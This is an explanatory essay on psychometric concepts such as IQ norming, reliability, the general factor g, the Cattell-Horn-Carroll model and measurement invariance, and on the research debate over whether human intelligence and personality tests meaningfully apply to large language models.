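# IQ, transfer and general ability: using human psychometric concepts to describe AI models

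## What an IQ score is and where the general factor comes from

Psychometrics is the science of measuring mental abilities and traits with tests. Its best-known measure is the intelligence quotient, or IQ, a score that compares one person's performance on a set of mental tasks with other people's. Psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century about what such scores mean, and especially about why people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now take many of the same tests, and researchers and journalists have begun to describe the models in the same terms.

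ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a Taiwanese news article from July 2026, reported that several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached an IQ of 136 on an unpublished test run by the evaluation site Tracking AI. The headline ranks the model above 99 percent of humans. For a person, a score of 136 means having done better than about 99 in 100 people of the same age. IQ scales are based on people's results, and GPT-5.6 has no age group to be compared with, so it is unclear what the number means for a model.

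### From raw score to IQ

An IQ score starts as a count of correct answers. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, for example, has 35 visual puzzles and a time limit of 25 minutes. In the sample puzzle, the test taker sees a grid of nine boxes with one empty and picks the missing shape from six options. Each correct answer earns one point, so the raw score ranges from 0 to 35. A raw score of 28 means little on its own, because it could reflect a strong test taker or easy puzzles.

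The publisher of an IQ test establishes what a score means by giving the test to a sample of people, called the norm group. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015), a report on the use of tests in US disability claims, advises that the norm group should represent the people who will later take the test. According to Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025), the norm group for the current edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5), a widely used test for adults, had 2,020 people. Pearson collected their results in 2023 and 2024 and matched the sample to the US census on five demographic variables.

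The publisher then converts raw scores to a scale on which the norm group has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean) of 15. If z is the number of standard deviations by which someone beats the average, then

IQ = 100 + 15 × z

The scale follows a bell curve, so each IQ corresponds to a percentile. An IQ of 130 is 2 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 98th percentile, and roughly 1 person in 44 scores higher. An IQ of 136 is 36/15 = 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 99th percentile, and roughly 1 person in 120 scores higher. The top of the scale is therefore based on few people. A norm group of 2,020 would include about 17 people with IQs above 136, and for the WAIS-5 those 17 would have to cover every age from 16 to 90.

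Both numbers are ranks among people. IQ does not measure an amount of intelligence the way kilograms measure mass, so a score of 136 does not mean 36 percent more intelligence than a score of 100.

A person's rank also depends on the comparison group. Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-Fifth Edition Score Report* (2024), a sample report for a 70-year-old woman, lists a raw score of 16 on Matrix Reasoning, a test of abstract patterns. Compared with people her own age, that converts to 12 on the scale for single subtests, which has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and puts her at the 75th percentile. Compared with people aged 20 to 34, the same raw score converts to 9, around the 37th percentile. Her scaled score for vocabulary is slightly higher when she is compared with the younger adults, at 16 instead of 15. Her scores on seven subtests, each relative to her own age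 group, add up to 82, which the norm tables convert to a full-scale IQ of 111, the 77th percentile.

ETtoday's article doesn't identify the norm group for the test on which GPT-5.6 scored 136, but a language model falls outside any human norm group. The Institute of Medicine warns that scores may be inaccurate, and readers may misinterpret them, when a test taker comes from outside the population that the norm group represents. The warning concerned people with disabilities and people from other language groups, who are far closer to the usual norm group than a language model is. How serious the mismatch is depends on measurement invariance, the condition that test takers with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

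### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives consistent results, for instance when the same person takes it twice. The sample WAIS-5 report gives a full-scale IQ of 111, with a standard error of 3 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from 106 to 116. In classical test theory, which treats each score as a true score plus random error, the standard error equals the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability). Here 3 = 15 × √(1 − 0.96), so the reliability is 0.96 out of a possible 1. That is very good, but a six-point gap between two people is still weak evidence that the higher scorer would come out ahead on a retest. Shorter tests tend to be less reliable. For Matrix Reasoning alone, the standard error in the same report works out to a little over 4 IQ points.

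Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use. The Institute of Medicine uses this standard professional definition, under which no test is valid or invalid in itself. During the First World War, testers in the United States gave nonverbal intelligence tests to soldiers who spoke no English, presumably because these soldiers would have failed a verbal test in English every time they took it. Their scores would have been reliable, and a fair measure of their English, but worthless as a measure of their reasoning.

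In psychology, a construct is the unobserved quality that a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning ability, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence of validity. Scores should correlate with scores on similar tests and much less with scores on dissimilar ones, and the test's content should cover the construct. People should also reach their answers by the process the test's designers intended. For example, a correct answer to a multiple-choice puzzle is poor evidence of reasoning if the test taker remembers the answer key.

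### The positive manifold and Spearman's inference

People with large vocabularies also tend to be better than average at rotating shapes in their heads, recalling lists of digits and spotting symbols quickly. Scores on different ability tests all correlate positively across test takers, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Some of these correlations could have been negative, for example if time spent on words had come at the expense of skill with shapes. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

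In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren's results in quite different subjects rose and fell together. Among six measures, the correlations ranged from 0.40 (between music and the ability to tell musical pitches apart) to 0.83 (between Classics and French). Spearman inferred that all the measures shared a common element, a general intelligence, which he later labelled g. In his account, performance on any one test depends on g and on a second ability specific to that test.

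A test's factor loading measures how strongly scores on that test follow the general factor. If two tests share only the general factor, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. For Spearman's data, the best-fitting loadings are about 0.96 for Classics, 0.88 for French, 0.67 for pitch discrimination and 0.65 for music. The product for Classics and French is 0.84, and the observed correlation is 0.83. For pitch discrimination and music, the product is 0.44 and the observed correlation is 0.40. Six loadings, one for each test, come close to reproducing all fifteen correlations.

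The general factor is weaker evidence about causes. One dimension can summarise a table of correlations even if no single thing in the head produces them. Spearman's contemporary Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, overlapping abilities would produce the same pattern. It is therefore safest to define the general factor statistically, as the single dimension that accounts for the largest share of the correlations.

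The size of that share follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that k tests all correlate with one another at r, and put each test on a scale where its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1, so that the total variance is k. The first principal component is the weighted combination of the tests that captures the most variance. With equal correlations it weights every test equally, and its variance is 1 + (k − 1)r: 1 for a test's correlation with itself, and r for its correlation with each of the other k − 1 tests. Its share of the total is therefore

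(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For 12 tests that correlate at 0.45, this comes to (1 + 11 × 0.45)/12 = 5.95/12, or about 50 percent, which is consistent with the 40 to 50 percent that Ilić and Gignac give as the usual figure in people. A little of the 50 percent is an artefact of having only 12 tests, since even with r = 0 the first component would account for 1/12 of the variance, about 8 percent. Strict factor analysis excludes the variance specific to each test, so in this simplified case the general factor's share is exactly r, or 45 percent.

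So saying that "g explains almost half of the variance" is another way of saying that the tests correlate at a bit under 0.5, and it is not additional evidence for g.

Because the general factor is calculated from correlations between test scores, it describes differences within a group. If everyone in a sample had the same ability, there would be no correlations and so no general factor, however clever they all were. A person's position on g is relative to others in the sample, so it makes no sense to ask how much of one person's mind consists of g.

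### Whether the choice of tests matters

The general factor might depend on which tests a psychologist includes. If every collection of tests, or battery, had its own g, the factor would not be general. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, checked this with 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart and the rest their relatives and spouses. The participants took 42 tests from three batteries, which different teams had developed with different ideas of what matters. One emphasises inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasises nonverbal reasoning and visual patterns, and the third was an early edition of the Wechsler scale. No task appeared in two batteries in the same form.

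The researchers extracted a general factor from each of the three batteries separately. The correlations between these factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00, so a person's rank on one battery's general factor is practically the same as their rank on the others.

This is strong evidence that g in people is not an accident of test selection, at least when the batteries are broad. All three batteries were designed to sample a wide range of abilities, and three narrow ones might not agree as well. The result also does not show what produces the factor, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge for its biological basis.

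Individual tests are much less interchangeable than whole batteries. In the same data, the loadings run from 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots, to 0.85, for working out family relationships from a family tree. Squaring a loading gives the proportion of a test's variance that it shares with the general factor, which averages about 38 percent over all 42 tests. The three vocabulary tests have loadings of 0.81 or 0.82, or about two thirds of their variance. Raven's Progressive Matrices, the classic test of abstract patterns and the model for many online IQ tests, has a loading of 0.67, or 45 percent of its variance. (The participants took a somewhat modified version, so its usual loading may be higher.) An IQ from a single puzzle test is therefore a noisier guide to general ability than an IQ from a full battery.

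### Broad and narrow abilities

Spearman's scheme of one general factor plus an ability specific to each test was too simple. Two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly than their loadings on g predict, and so do two memory tests. Johnson and colleagues likewise found that a model with only a general factor for each battery fitted the data clearly worse than a model with intermediate factors. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, describe how psychologists responded. In 1938, Louis Thurstone proposed explaining test scores with seven "primary mental abilities", among them verbal fluency and spatial visualization. Later researchers, John Carroll above all, reconciled this with Spearman by arranging the abilities in a hierarchy.

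The result is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after Carroll and two other psychologists, Raymond Cattell and John Horn. It has the general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow abilities at the bottom. According to Ilić and Gignac, recent versions have about 16 broad abilities, and researchers commonly study seven of them.

| Broad ability | What it covers | Example of a test for people |
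| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | Raven's Progressive Matrices |
| Comprehension-knowledge | Understanding and communicating the knowledge of one's culture | Vocabulary |
| Short-term memory | Holding a small amount of information for under a minute | Repeating a string of digits |
| Visual processing | Perceiving and manipulating visual patterns | Mental rotation of shapes |
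| Quantitative knowledge | Knowing mathematical symbols, operations and procedures | Arithmetic |
| Processing speed | Doing simple mental operations quickly | Judging two briefly shown images |
| Reading and writing | Handling written language | Reading comprehension |

The contrast between the first two rows matters most for what follows. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. Comprehension-knowledge, also called crystallized ability, is what a person has learned and can use. In people, fluid ability declines with age while crystallized ability grows, as Pothos and Widdows note. The 70-year-old in Pearson's sample report fits that pattern: comparison with young adults lowers the matrix score and raises the vocabulary score.

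Among broad abilities, fluid reasoning is often statistically indistinguishable from the general factor, g. Among single tests, however, tests of knowledge tend to have the highest g loadings, as with the vocabulary tests above. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, call this the "g paradox" and propose to solve it with two separate general factors. Others think that knowledge tests load highly because people with strong fluid reasoning have learned more over a lifetime. On that view, a vocabulary test measures general ability only because the people who take it have had broadly similar schooling and chances to learn words.

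### Language models and benchmarks

A language model learns words differently from a person. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually train it in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This gives the model most of its knowledge and a tendency to continue any text plausibly, which is not yet the same as answering questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training rewards successful attempts so that similar ones become more likely. Developers choose what goes into each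 stage, and they can include a great deal of practice on the kinds of task that tests contain.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, one of the best known, consists of school mathematics word problems. In a typical problem, the ratio of boys to girls among 180 children is 5:7, the boys share $3,900, and the model has to work out how much each boy gets ($52). The result is usually the percentage of correct answers, which in psychometric terms is a raw score. This score isn't based on a comparison with a norm group, so a language model gets an IQ only when someone converts its raw score using norms from people.

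Researchers can compute a general factor for AI models without human test data. Ilić and Gignac treat each benchmark as a test and each model as a test taker. With enough of both, the correlations, loadings and first factor can be calculated as they are for people. A model's position on that factor ranks it among other models but doesn't show where it would stand among humans.

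## Three views on applying human measurement concepts to AI models

Researchers disagree about how much of human psychometrics applies to language models. Some give models the same tests as people and interpret the results in much the same way. Others calculate correlations and factors for models but don't place the results on a human scale. A third group thinks it is a mistake to infer a human trait from a model's score, at least until someone has shown that the test works for models.

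### Human tests as a yardstick for AI

Much of the interest in giving models human tests comes from wanting to know how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no settled meaning, but people mostly use it for AI with roughly the range of mental abilities that a person has. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". They use psychology because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and because they consider the CHC model, which is based on a century of factor analysis, the best-tested account of the abilities that make up general intelligence.

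Their method splits general intelligence into ten broad abilities adapted from the CHC model, each worth 10 percentage points divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, their version of fluid reasoning, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for inferring an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 scored 7 of these 10 points, with half the points for induction, none for inferring rules and full marks for the rest.

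| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving an integral | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring the rule in a card-sorting game | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing the list | 2 | 4 |
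| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judging which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying out a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These totals are not IQs, because there is no norm group, so GPT-5's 57 doesn't mean that it beats 57 percent of people. A grader judges by hand whether a model can do each kind of task, using the best tests available at the time. A total of 100 means mastering everything on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from merely having a college degree, so many well-educated adults would presumably score below 100.

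The total also depends on how one combines the parts. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest component limits its power, but a plain sum can be high even when one component is very weak. Their example is a system that scores 90 overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and so in effect has amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same profiles with a family of averages that penalise imbalance, and GPT-5 drops to about 24 percent. The geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores is zero because one of them is zero. I trust the profile much more than any of these totals.

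Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 is no longer current. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a September 2026 blog post from the consultancy Forrester, reports results for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Earlier leading models had scored about 1 percent. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark organisers' software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own software, which improved its memory. Astra's reasoning score under the definition would presumably be well above GPT-5's. Its long-term memory may have improved less, because it loses whatever it learns during a run when the run ends.

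*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would add the human sample that the AGI score lacks. Evaluators would give unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Both groups would get the same instructions, response format and tools. Each system would then receive a percentile for each of ten faculties, such as attention, reasoning and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). So far the proposal profiles only hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say several faculties, including learning and attention, lack good tests.

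The argument for comparing people and models this way is that if both get the same items and scoring, a correct answer is correct whoever gives it, and a difference in scores is a difference in performance. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) makes the related point that tests with human norms already allow a direct comparison between models and the human population.

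This argument works for performance on the tasks themselves, but people usually want to draw conclusions about ability. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends testing people on the exact items and wording that the model gets, but warns against assuming that the model solves them the way people do. It is also hard to test people and models under equal conditions. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system with its built-in tools, and they acknowledge that this is a little like concluding that a calculator makes its owner more intelligent.

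Breadth is another difficulty. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the CHC-based definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that a system can't pass by doing well on only a few that suit it. But this kind of breadth only requires a system to cover many domains, not to cope with conditions unlike those it has met before.

### Keeping the statistics and dropping the human scale

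Some researchers who started with human norms have moved away from them. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues built a benchmark with model-based norms after models scored at the top and bottom of the human scale. In *Defining intelligence* (2024), Gignac and Szodorai make the theoretical case for treating models as their own population.

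They define artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to use computational algorithms to complete a novel, standardised task with "veridical scoring". They define human intelligence the same way, but with perceptual and cognitive processes in place of algorithms. "Maximal" means the best a system can do, so a failure caused by a badly worded prompt doesn't count against it. "Veridical" means that answers are objectively right or wrong, which excludes personality questionnaires. "Novel" excludes tasks the system has already practised, and this condition causes most of the difficulty.

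Gignac and Szodorai also use "general intelligence" differently from most people in AI. Ilić and Gignac explain that the positive manifold appears in people at every level of ability, so "general" refers to how abilities correlate, not their level. By analogy, AGI would be a pattern of positive correlations among abilities across AI systems. A group of weak models could show this pattern as clearly as a group of strong ones, but a single model couldn't show it.

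Many public arguments about AGI are about whether one model has reached a certain level. For example, Forrester reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and that Gary Marcus, a co-author of the CHC-based definition, objected that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. Whether a model has reached that level is a reasonable question, but Gignac and Szodorai's definition doesn't help to settle it. The advantage of their definition is that it lets researchers determine the generality of AI from a table of test scores.

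Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the ability to succeed at novel tasks. Even a clear general factor wouldn't show that AI models are intelligent in this sense, because the tasks might not be new to them. Someone who has studied French for five years does well on a French exam because of achievement, whatever their ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that the evidence supported "artificial achievement" and expertise more than artificial intelligence. Ilić and Gignac left the question open in their factor study of 591 models and called what they measured "artificial general ability".

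The distinction is useful but hard to apply. A puzzle that no person has seen may still resemble thousands of examples in a model's training data, and outsiders usually can't check. The 2024 verdict is also old for this field. According to Forrester, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software libraries during unfamiliar games to solve them. Remembered answers can't easily explain that, although practice on similar games could have helped.

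Psychometric methods can also shorten benchmarks. The HellaSwag benchmark, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, has 10,042 questions, while human intelligence tests typically have 15 to 60. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025) used the results of 591 models to build versions of HellaSwag, GSM8K and the reading benchmark Winogrande with about 60 questions each. Reliability was between 0.96 and 0.99, and scores on the short and long versions correlated at about 0.90.

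Those reliabilities depend partly on the sample. A reliability of 0.96 among all 591 models means that error accounts for 0.04 of the variance. Among models whose scores spread only half as widely, the total variance is a quarter as large, so with the same amount of error the reliability falls to 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84. A short test that separates good models from bad ones may therefore rank the leading few poorly. Short tests are also practical for people to take, which the proposal presents as a route to direct comparison between humans and AI. That comparison would again raise the question of whether the scores mean the same thing for both.

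### The dispute over whether AI has an IQ

In 2023, writers on AI risk argued over whether it makes sense to think of AI as having something like an IQ. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the everyday concept of intelligence by comparing it with strength. Someone who calls Mike Tyson stronger than a grandmother is predicting that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights. The prediction requires only that these abilities tend to go together, not that strength has some essence. The word "strength" would be useless if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights.

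The post gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. On that comparison, intelligence is about as unified a trait as strength. The post extends the idea to AI, where larger networks with more training data get better at many tasks at once, and GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-2 on both halves of the SAT.

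Critics answered that AI abilities have arrived in the wrong order. If AI had an IQ, they argued, knowing a model's level would tell us which abilities to expect next, as it roughly does for a child. But computers mastered chess, which people once considered a peak of intelligence along with logic, long before they could hold a conversation. GPT-4 passed difficult exams but miscounted the letters in a word. Critics also objected that people have nearly the same equipment, including eyes, long-term memory and language, while AI systems can lack any of these, so it isn't sensible to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

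Defenders replied that this standard is too strict. They meant only that a model that improves at one task has probably improved at others, and GPT-4 had improved at a great many.

Both sides can be right because their claims are about different things. Abilities could correlate strongly across language models even if the order of task difficulty is nothing like the human one. In that case a general score for models would be informative, but converting it to an IQ would mislead, because people interpret an IQ of 136 as what a person with that score can do. The equipment objection limits the claim to systems that can at least attempt the same tasks.

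### The case against reading human traits into scores

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) say they think it is an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the same human trait. They compare it to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 wouldn't mean the robot had died, because the arm has no pulse.

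Their reasoning starts from how psychologists build a test. They choose a behaviour, propose a trait that would explain it and write items that should reflect the trait. Then they estimate from a sample of people how closely each item follows the trait, and revise the test until it works. This process can fail at two points when it is applied to a language model.

Population mismatch means that the estimates come from people and may not hold for models. In the simplest version, the score X on an item depends on the trait ξ as

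X = α + λξ + ε

where α is the score of someone at the zero point of the trait, λ is the loading and ε is random error. Suppose that ξ is reasoning ability in standard deviations from the human average, and that on some vocabulary test α is 10 and λ is 5 for people. A person who scores 20 is then probably about 2 standard deviations above average. Now suppose that models learn so many words in pretraining that for them α is 20 and λ is 1. A model with the same score of 20 is at the human average. These numbers are invented, but they show why identical items and scoring aren't enough. The comparison needs measurement invariance, under which α, λ and the distribution of the error are the same for both groups.

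Construct mismatch is a deeper problem. The trait itself was abstracted from human behaviour, which depends on having a body and a social life, so it may not be a sensible way to describe how models differ from one another. Anxiety might be meaningless for a model, and a trait that matters a great deal in models might have no human counterpart.

Sühr and colleagues add that many studies were almost bound to find a human-like result. People's average scores on the personality test they discuss lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Such tests include reversed items, on which agreement lowers the score. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the normal items and 2 on the reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, its average is 3, which is within the human range, so it would look human without having any personality.

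The heart-rate analogy is more convincing for personality than for ability. A robot arm has no pulse, but whether models can reason is disputed, and solving a new logic problem is better evidence of reasoning than a heart-rate reading from a robot arm is of a pulse. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people can reveal something about what models can do. They also say that nobody can prove that models lack personality, and that researchers can only test whether the human model of personality fits the AI models' answers. Their argument is therefore less absolute than the phrase "ontological error" suggests. It requires anyone who infers a human trait from a score to justify the inference, which evidence of invariance could do.

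The same criticism applies to benchmarks that computer scientists designed for AI. MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. With a simple average over questions, a model that is 10 percentage points better than another at law and 50 points worse at chemistry scores higher, because it gains about 176 correct answers in law and loses about 152 in chemistry. Nothing about general intelligence justifies that weighting. A new benchmark's correlation with older ones doesn't show that it measures general intelligence either, since all of them might reflect the amount of computation used in pretraining.

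Sühr and colleagues still consider benchmarks useful for ranking models. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition test sets, models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. But such rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, so a comparison between a model and a person on one task may not hold on another.

The AI-specific tests that some researchers want don't exist yet. Researchers would first have to decide whether a model counts as one test taker or a population of them, and what a representative sample of models would be when thousands of them derive from a few originals. Psychologists can't control what a person has learned, but AI researchers can fix a model's training data, or change one detail of a question and give it to the same model again.

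### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the word "intelligence" from evaluation. They identify three assumptions behind its use. Generality is the aim of building systems that do well across many tasks. Stability is the assumption that some fixed set of tasks captures what matters. Realism is the assumption that intelligence is a real underlying property that produces success on those tasks. They argue that evaluation needs only generality.

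In their notation, f(t) is a model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the distribution of tasks it might face. Generality is the average of f(t) over Q. Stability is the same average over a fixed list of tasks. Realism is the claim that each score is a function of k hidden numbers that describe the model.

To show that generality can exist without the other two, they imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises average performance over all three sports and succeeds. The second prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and makes no progress, because the sports require incompatible designs.

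The example does little damage to realism, because it just assumes that k hidden numbers fail to account for the robot's performance. That assumption also can't hold for every k. With three sports and k = 3, the hidden numbers could be the robot's scores at handball, badminton and polo, which would account for its performance perfectly. Realism is a substantial claim only if a few numbers, or just one, account for scores on many tasks. Whether they do is an empirical question, and factor analysis is one way to study it.

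Dhar and colleagues also argue that two models can have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore propose plotting success against difficulty and defining generality as 1/S, where S measures how widely a model's successes spread along the difficulty scale. This second measure can disagree badly with the first. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of about 3.5, while a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 has about 1.2. The more capable model gets the lower score, so the number is of little use without a separate measure of capability.

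It is sensible to report average performance over a wide range of tasks. Dhar and colleagues also derive that using n tasks instead of one shrinks the guaranteed margin of error for new tasks of the same kind by a factor of about √n, so 16 tasks reduce it to about a quarter. But someone still has to choose Q, even if "generality" replaces "intelligence", and a model's average over programming tasks may be very different from its average over household advice.

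### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over whether a test measures the same thing in models as in humans. Placing a model at a human percentile for reasoning requires that the test measure reasoning in both. Ranking models against one another requires only that the benchmark measure the same thing in each model, which it may not do if one of them has trained for it.

Transfer matters most to the distinction between intelligence and achievement. If training a model on one kind of task improves its performance on quite different tasks, its scores are evidence of something broader than practice. If the model improves only on similar tasks, "artificial achievement" is the better description, and a high total on a ten-ability checklist could come from training for each ability separately.

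Gignac and Szodorai define general intelligence by the general factor. The CHC-based score does not depend on a general factor, since it adds up ten abilities. Sühr and colleagues could accept that the factor exists and still deny that it is intelligence, on the grounds that it may only reflect model size and training data.

These researchers disagree less about prediction than one might expect. Dhar and colleagues argue that intelligence benchmarks are poor predictors of which models people prefer or which do well at practical tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer their score as a direct predictor of automation, and Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests can't replace testing a system on the work it will actually do. It is still unclear how much a general score adds to the results of that more direct test, or how well it predicts performance when no such test has been run.

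## Whether human tests measure the same thing in AI models

Two groups can get very different scores on a fair test. Basketball players get higher readings from a tape measure than jockeys do, and the comparison is fair because the tape gives the same reading for the same height in either group. Measurement invariance is the equivalent condition for mental tests. Sühr and colleagues use a definition that the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993:

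F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), for every ability level y and every group g

Here X is the score, ξ is the underlying ability, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. If a tester knows someone's ability, learning their group shouldn't change the tester's guess about their score.

Without invariance, people and AI models can get the same score with different levels of ability. In the linear model X = α + λξ + ε, if α = 10 and λ = 5 for people, as before, a score of 20 means ξ = 2, ignoring the error ε. If α = 18 and λ = 4 for AI models, the same score means ξ = (20 − 18)/4 = 0.5. The ranking can also reverse, since a person with ξ = 1 would score 15, five points below that AI model, despite being more able.

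Psychologists distinguish several degrees of invariance. Configural invariance means that the same items go with the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance adds equal loadings (λ), and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts (α). If models had λ = 5, as people do, but α = 18, a five-point gap would mean one standard deviation of ability between two models, as it does between two people, but a comparison between a model and a person would be wrong by eight points. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore treats scalar invariance, or its equivalent for rating scales, as the minimum for comparing scores across groups.

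### How factor analysis tests for invariance

Researchers test for invariance by giving the same items to a large sample from each group and fitting the same factor model to both samples. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between the groups, then force the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts as well. Each restriction makes the fit at least a little worse, and if one makes it much worse, that degree of invariance does not hold.

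*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) ran this test on people's answers to a questionnaire and answers simulated by a language model. Even the least restrictive version failed, with a comparative fit index of 0.894, where 1 is a perfect fit and the value should normally be at least 0.90. The stricter versions did worse. The test failed even though the simulated answers were close to the real medians.

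Similar average scores are weak evidence that a test measures the same thing in people and models, because an average depends on α, λ and average ability together. In the example above, people with an average ξ of 2 and models with an average ξ of 0.5 would both average 20. Sühr and colleagues apply the psychologist Paul Meehl's principle that a theory gains support only from a test it could easily have failed. Their cautionary example is the saliency map, an image that highlights what a neural network supposedly relied on. These maps looked convincing until researchers found that networks with random weights produced similar ones.

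Factor analysis also needs test takers who differ from one another, which is a practical problem with models. In *Nonhuman Intelligence*, the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux described 26 matrix puzzles in words and gave them to Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, fifty times. A one-factor model fitted the human data for these puzzles very well, but Claude's answers varied too little between runs for Cremieux to fit the same model to them.

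### Questionnaires about personality and attitudes

Most studies of whether human tests are valid for models concern personality traits, not abilities. Sühr and colleagues compare the loadings of one personality inventory item in people and in GPT-4. The item asks respondents to rate whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things, and it is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 36 percent of the variance in answers. Across 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6 percent of the variance. The item's loading on neuroticism was almost the same, at 0.24, so in GPT-4 it measured neuroticism about as well as open-mindedness.

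The result is weaker than it looks, because the 100 runs all came from one model and differed through random sampling of its words. There is little reason to expect the same factors in those runs as in the answers of 470 different people. The researchers also had to leave out 18 of the inventory's 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

A larger study avoids this problem by counting each model as one respondent. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. The inventory mixes forward items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, with reversed ones, such as "I keep my cool". Let θ be a respondent's trait level, b a habit of answering high or low whatever the question, and m the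 midpoint of the scale. The respondent's expected averages are then

forward items: θ + b
reversed items: 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the habit moves them in the same direction. Their correlation ρ is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in the habit. The habit's share of the variation is (1 + ρ)/2.

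For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so the habit accounted for 9 percent of the differences between people and 84 percent of the differences between models. Across all five traits, it accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the differences in people and 81 to 90 percent in models. Five of the models answered every item with the same number.

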